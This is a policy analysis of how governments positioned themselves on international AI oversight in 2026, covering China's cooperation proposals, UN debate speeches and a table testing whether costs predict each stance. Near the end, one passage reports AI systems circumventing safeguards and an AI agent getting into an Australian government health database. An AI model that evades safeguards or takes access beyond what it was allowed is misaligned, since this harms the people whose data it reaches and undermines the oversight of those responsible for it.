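China has offered to lead international cooperation on AI, with an emphasis on helping developing countries. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution China had sponsored on building AI capacity in poorer countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai.

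The official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded to the San Francisco Declaration with *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). China would lose access to technology if such pacts succeeded, so cost easily explains its objection. Its offers to poorer countries also fit the expectation that it would champion them, and those offers could win it diplomatic support and customers for its models.

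None of this shows that China would accept limits on its own frontier models. The United States and China took opposite positions on international governance at the Security Council meeting on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But as long as the United States rejects a global institution, China can support one with little risk of having to obey it. Observers also see the two countries moving further apart, as in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

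The United States and China are still talking to some extent. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents as one of the three main strands of AI diplomacy visible in September, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and UN processes. Such a deal would fall far short of a cap on development, but it would give the two governments some practice in sharing information about dangerous systems.

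### What governments said at the UN

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that the United States "totally rejects", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", though he promised to watch the technology closely. At the Security Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

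Macron wanted more oversight but also said France would take part in the race to develop frontier models. He urged every region to build its own computing power and language models. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked technology companies for promoting a race without ethical limits and called for governments to regulate them.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of 11 other governments. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a slowdown would let a few countries or companies control access to the technology.

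Nigeria objected more strongly to putting risks first. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could help wage war, but stressed what it could do for healthcare, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and offered AI companies limited liability and tax incentives.

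India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and use them according to its own priorities. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa wanted an African stake in writing the rules and tied this to the continent's minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo, a major source of cobalt, also linked AI to its minerals and supported a fund to build skills and capacity. Bangladesh asked for affordable technology and training.

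South Korea proposed a "Global AI Hub" to spread the benefits of AI. Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for generative AI that it had launched with other governments. Türkiye made the most ambitious legal demand of the 11, calling for a UN convention on AI.

### How well do costs predict these positions?

The table compares several governments' positions with those their costs and exposure would predict. The predictions follow the reasoning about limits on frontier AI, so they are only a rough guide to how a government will respond to a declaration about testing or supply chains. The judgements in the last column are the author's.

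| Government | What costs and exposure suggest | Position in 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Resist limits | Rejected global control and signed neither oversight declaration | Good |
| Canada, Germany | Support oversight | Signed the September Call; Canada also signed in Paris | Good |
| Bangladesh, DR Congo | Ask for access | Asked for technology, skills or funding | Good |
| South Korea | Protect chip sales | Joined Pax Silica and asked to share AI's benefits | Partial |
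| India | Support oversight, to protect digital jobs | Defended national models and joined Pax Silica | Poor |
| Nigeria, Argentina | Little reason to resist limits | Opposed putting risks or regulation first | Poor |
| United Arab Emirates | Resist limits that would reduce the value of its American data-centre deal | Signed the September Call and the San Francisco pact | Poor |

The American refusal follows costs most clearly, since the United States has the most to lose from a limit. But Trump rejected global control even though the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for common international standards, so his government is not just defending what the companies say they want. A general dislike of international institutions probably also contributes to its position.

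Argentina has no leading AI developer to protect, yet it made an argument similar to the American one. Milei's hostility to regulation is enough to explain this. If a government that doesn't face the American costs can take the American position, costs may explain less of that position than they seem to. Argentina does have something to gain, however, because tax incentives and limited liability could attract AI companies that want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

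Nigeria's position fits its costs better if they include waiting longer for the benefits of better models under a limit. But Kenya and South Africa could expect similar benefits, and they signed the September Call. The Call's promise not to widen the gap in access may have reassured them, but Nigeria still gave a much more sceptical speech three days later.

In 2026 India defended the right to develop its own AI models, although the leading ones were American and Chinese. This resembles its resistance to a global emissions goal in 2009, because in both cases it expected the cost to fall mainly in the future. The explanation is plausible, but including future costs makes it harder to test whether groupings follow costs, because almost any country can hope to have an AI industry one day.

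South Korea gains from working with the United States but exports even more to China, so a pact against Chinese access to technology could be expensive for it. It still signed one, and its reliance on American military protection gives it a reason to cooperate that export figures don't reflect.

Barbados is hard to classify because its demand was about procedure, and costs and exposure explain such demands poorly. A small state with no control over chips or models may want a vote whatever the rules turn out to be. At Copenhagen, Tuvalu and Venezuela had similar objections to a text written by a small group, though their interests in climate policy were nearly opposite.

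### Can a country support both oversight and the race?

Five members of Pax Silica also signed the September Call: Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Finland and Norway started the Call and later signed the Paris declaration. Going by the May list of Pax Silica members, they are the only two countries in all three groupings.

Explaining why Norway joined Pax Silica, its trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, said the initiative could improve Norwegian companies' access to advanced technology and strengthen the country's security. Norway has also kept working on oversight. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it leads Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. In the same week as the Paris declaration, Norway agreed to work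 with Britain on both computing power and AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These commitments are compatible for now, since a country can want both reliable supplies of chips and testing of the models that run on them. Finland and Norway have no leading developers, so mandatory testing would cost them little, while good relations with the United States bring them trade and protection. Norway behaved similarly in the climate talks, where it belonged to the Umbrella Group but opposed its American, Canadian and Japanese partners on forest credits.

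Joining a supply-chain initiative also doesn't commit a country to every later step. Finland and Norway are not among the nine named signatories of the San Francisco pact. The pact had ten signatories, according to Indian and Chinese reports, so if the list of nine is accurate, at most one of Finland and Norway can have signed at the start.

If the United States opposed a real cap on frontier AI, Norway might have to decide whether the cap was worth risking its access to American technology. The choice would be harder for the United Arab Emirates, which has an American data-centre project to protect. Its signature on the September Call is weak evidence that it would accept a cap, because the Call imposed no cost on it.

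Recent incidents may explain some of the support for oversight better than costs do. The September Call mentions AI systems that had circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed it and two days later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. An incident like that can make a government feel exposed even if it has no view on superintelligence. The United States has also had serious incidents, but they did not persuade Trump to accept global control.

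### Where could talks on limits begin?

Governments have planned several meetings on AI, but none of them has announced plans to negotiate a cap or a pause at any of these meetings. The UN will hold its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Britain wants its G20 presidency to produce a single set of global principles and standards. Japan also hopes to host a summit, but has not set a date.
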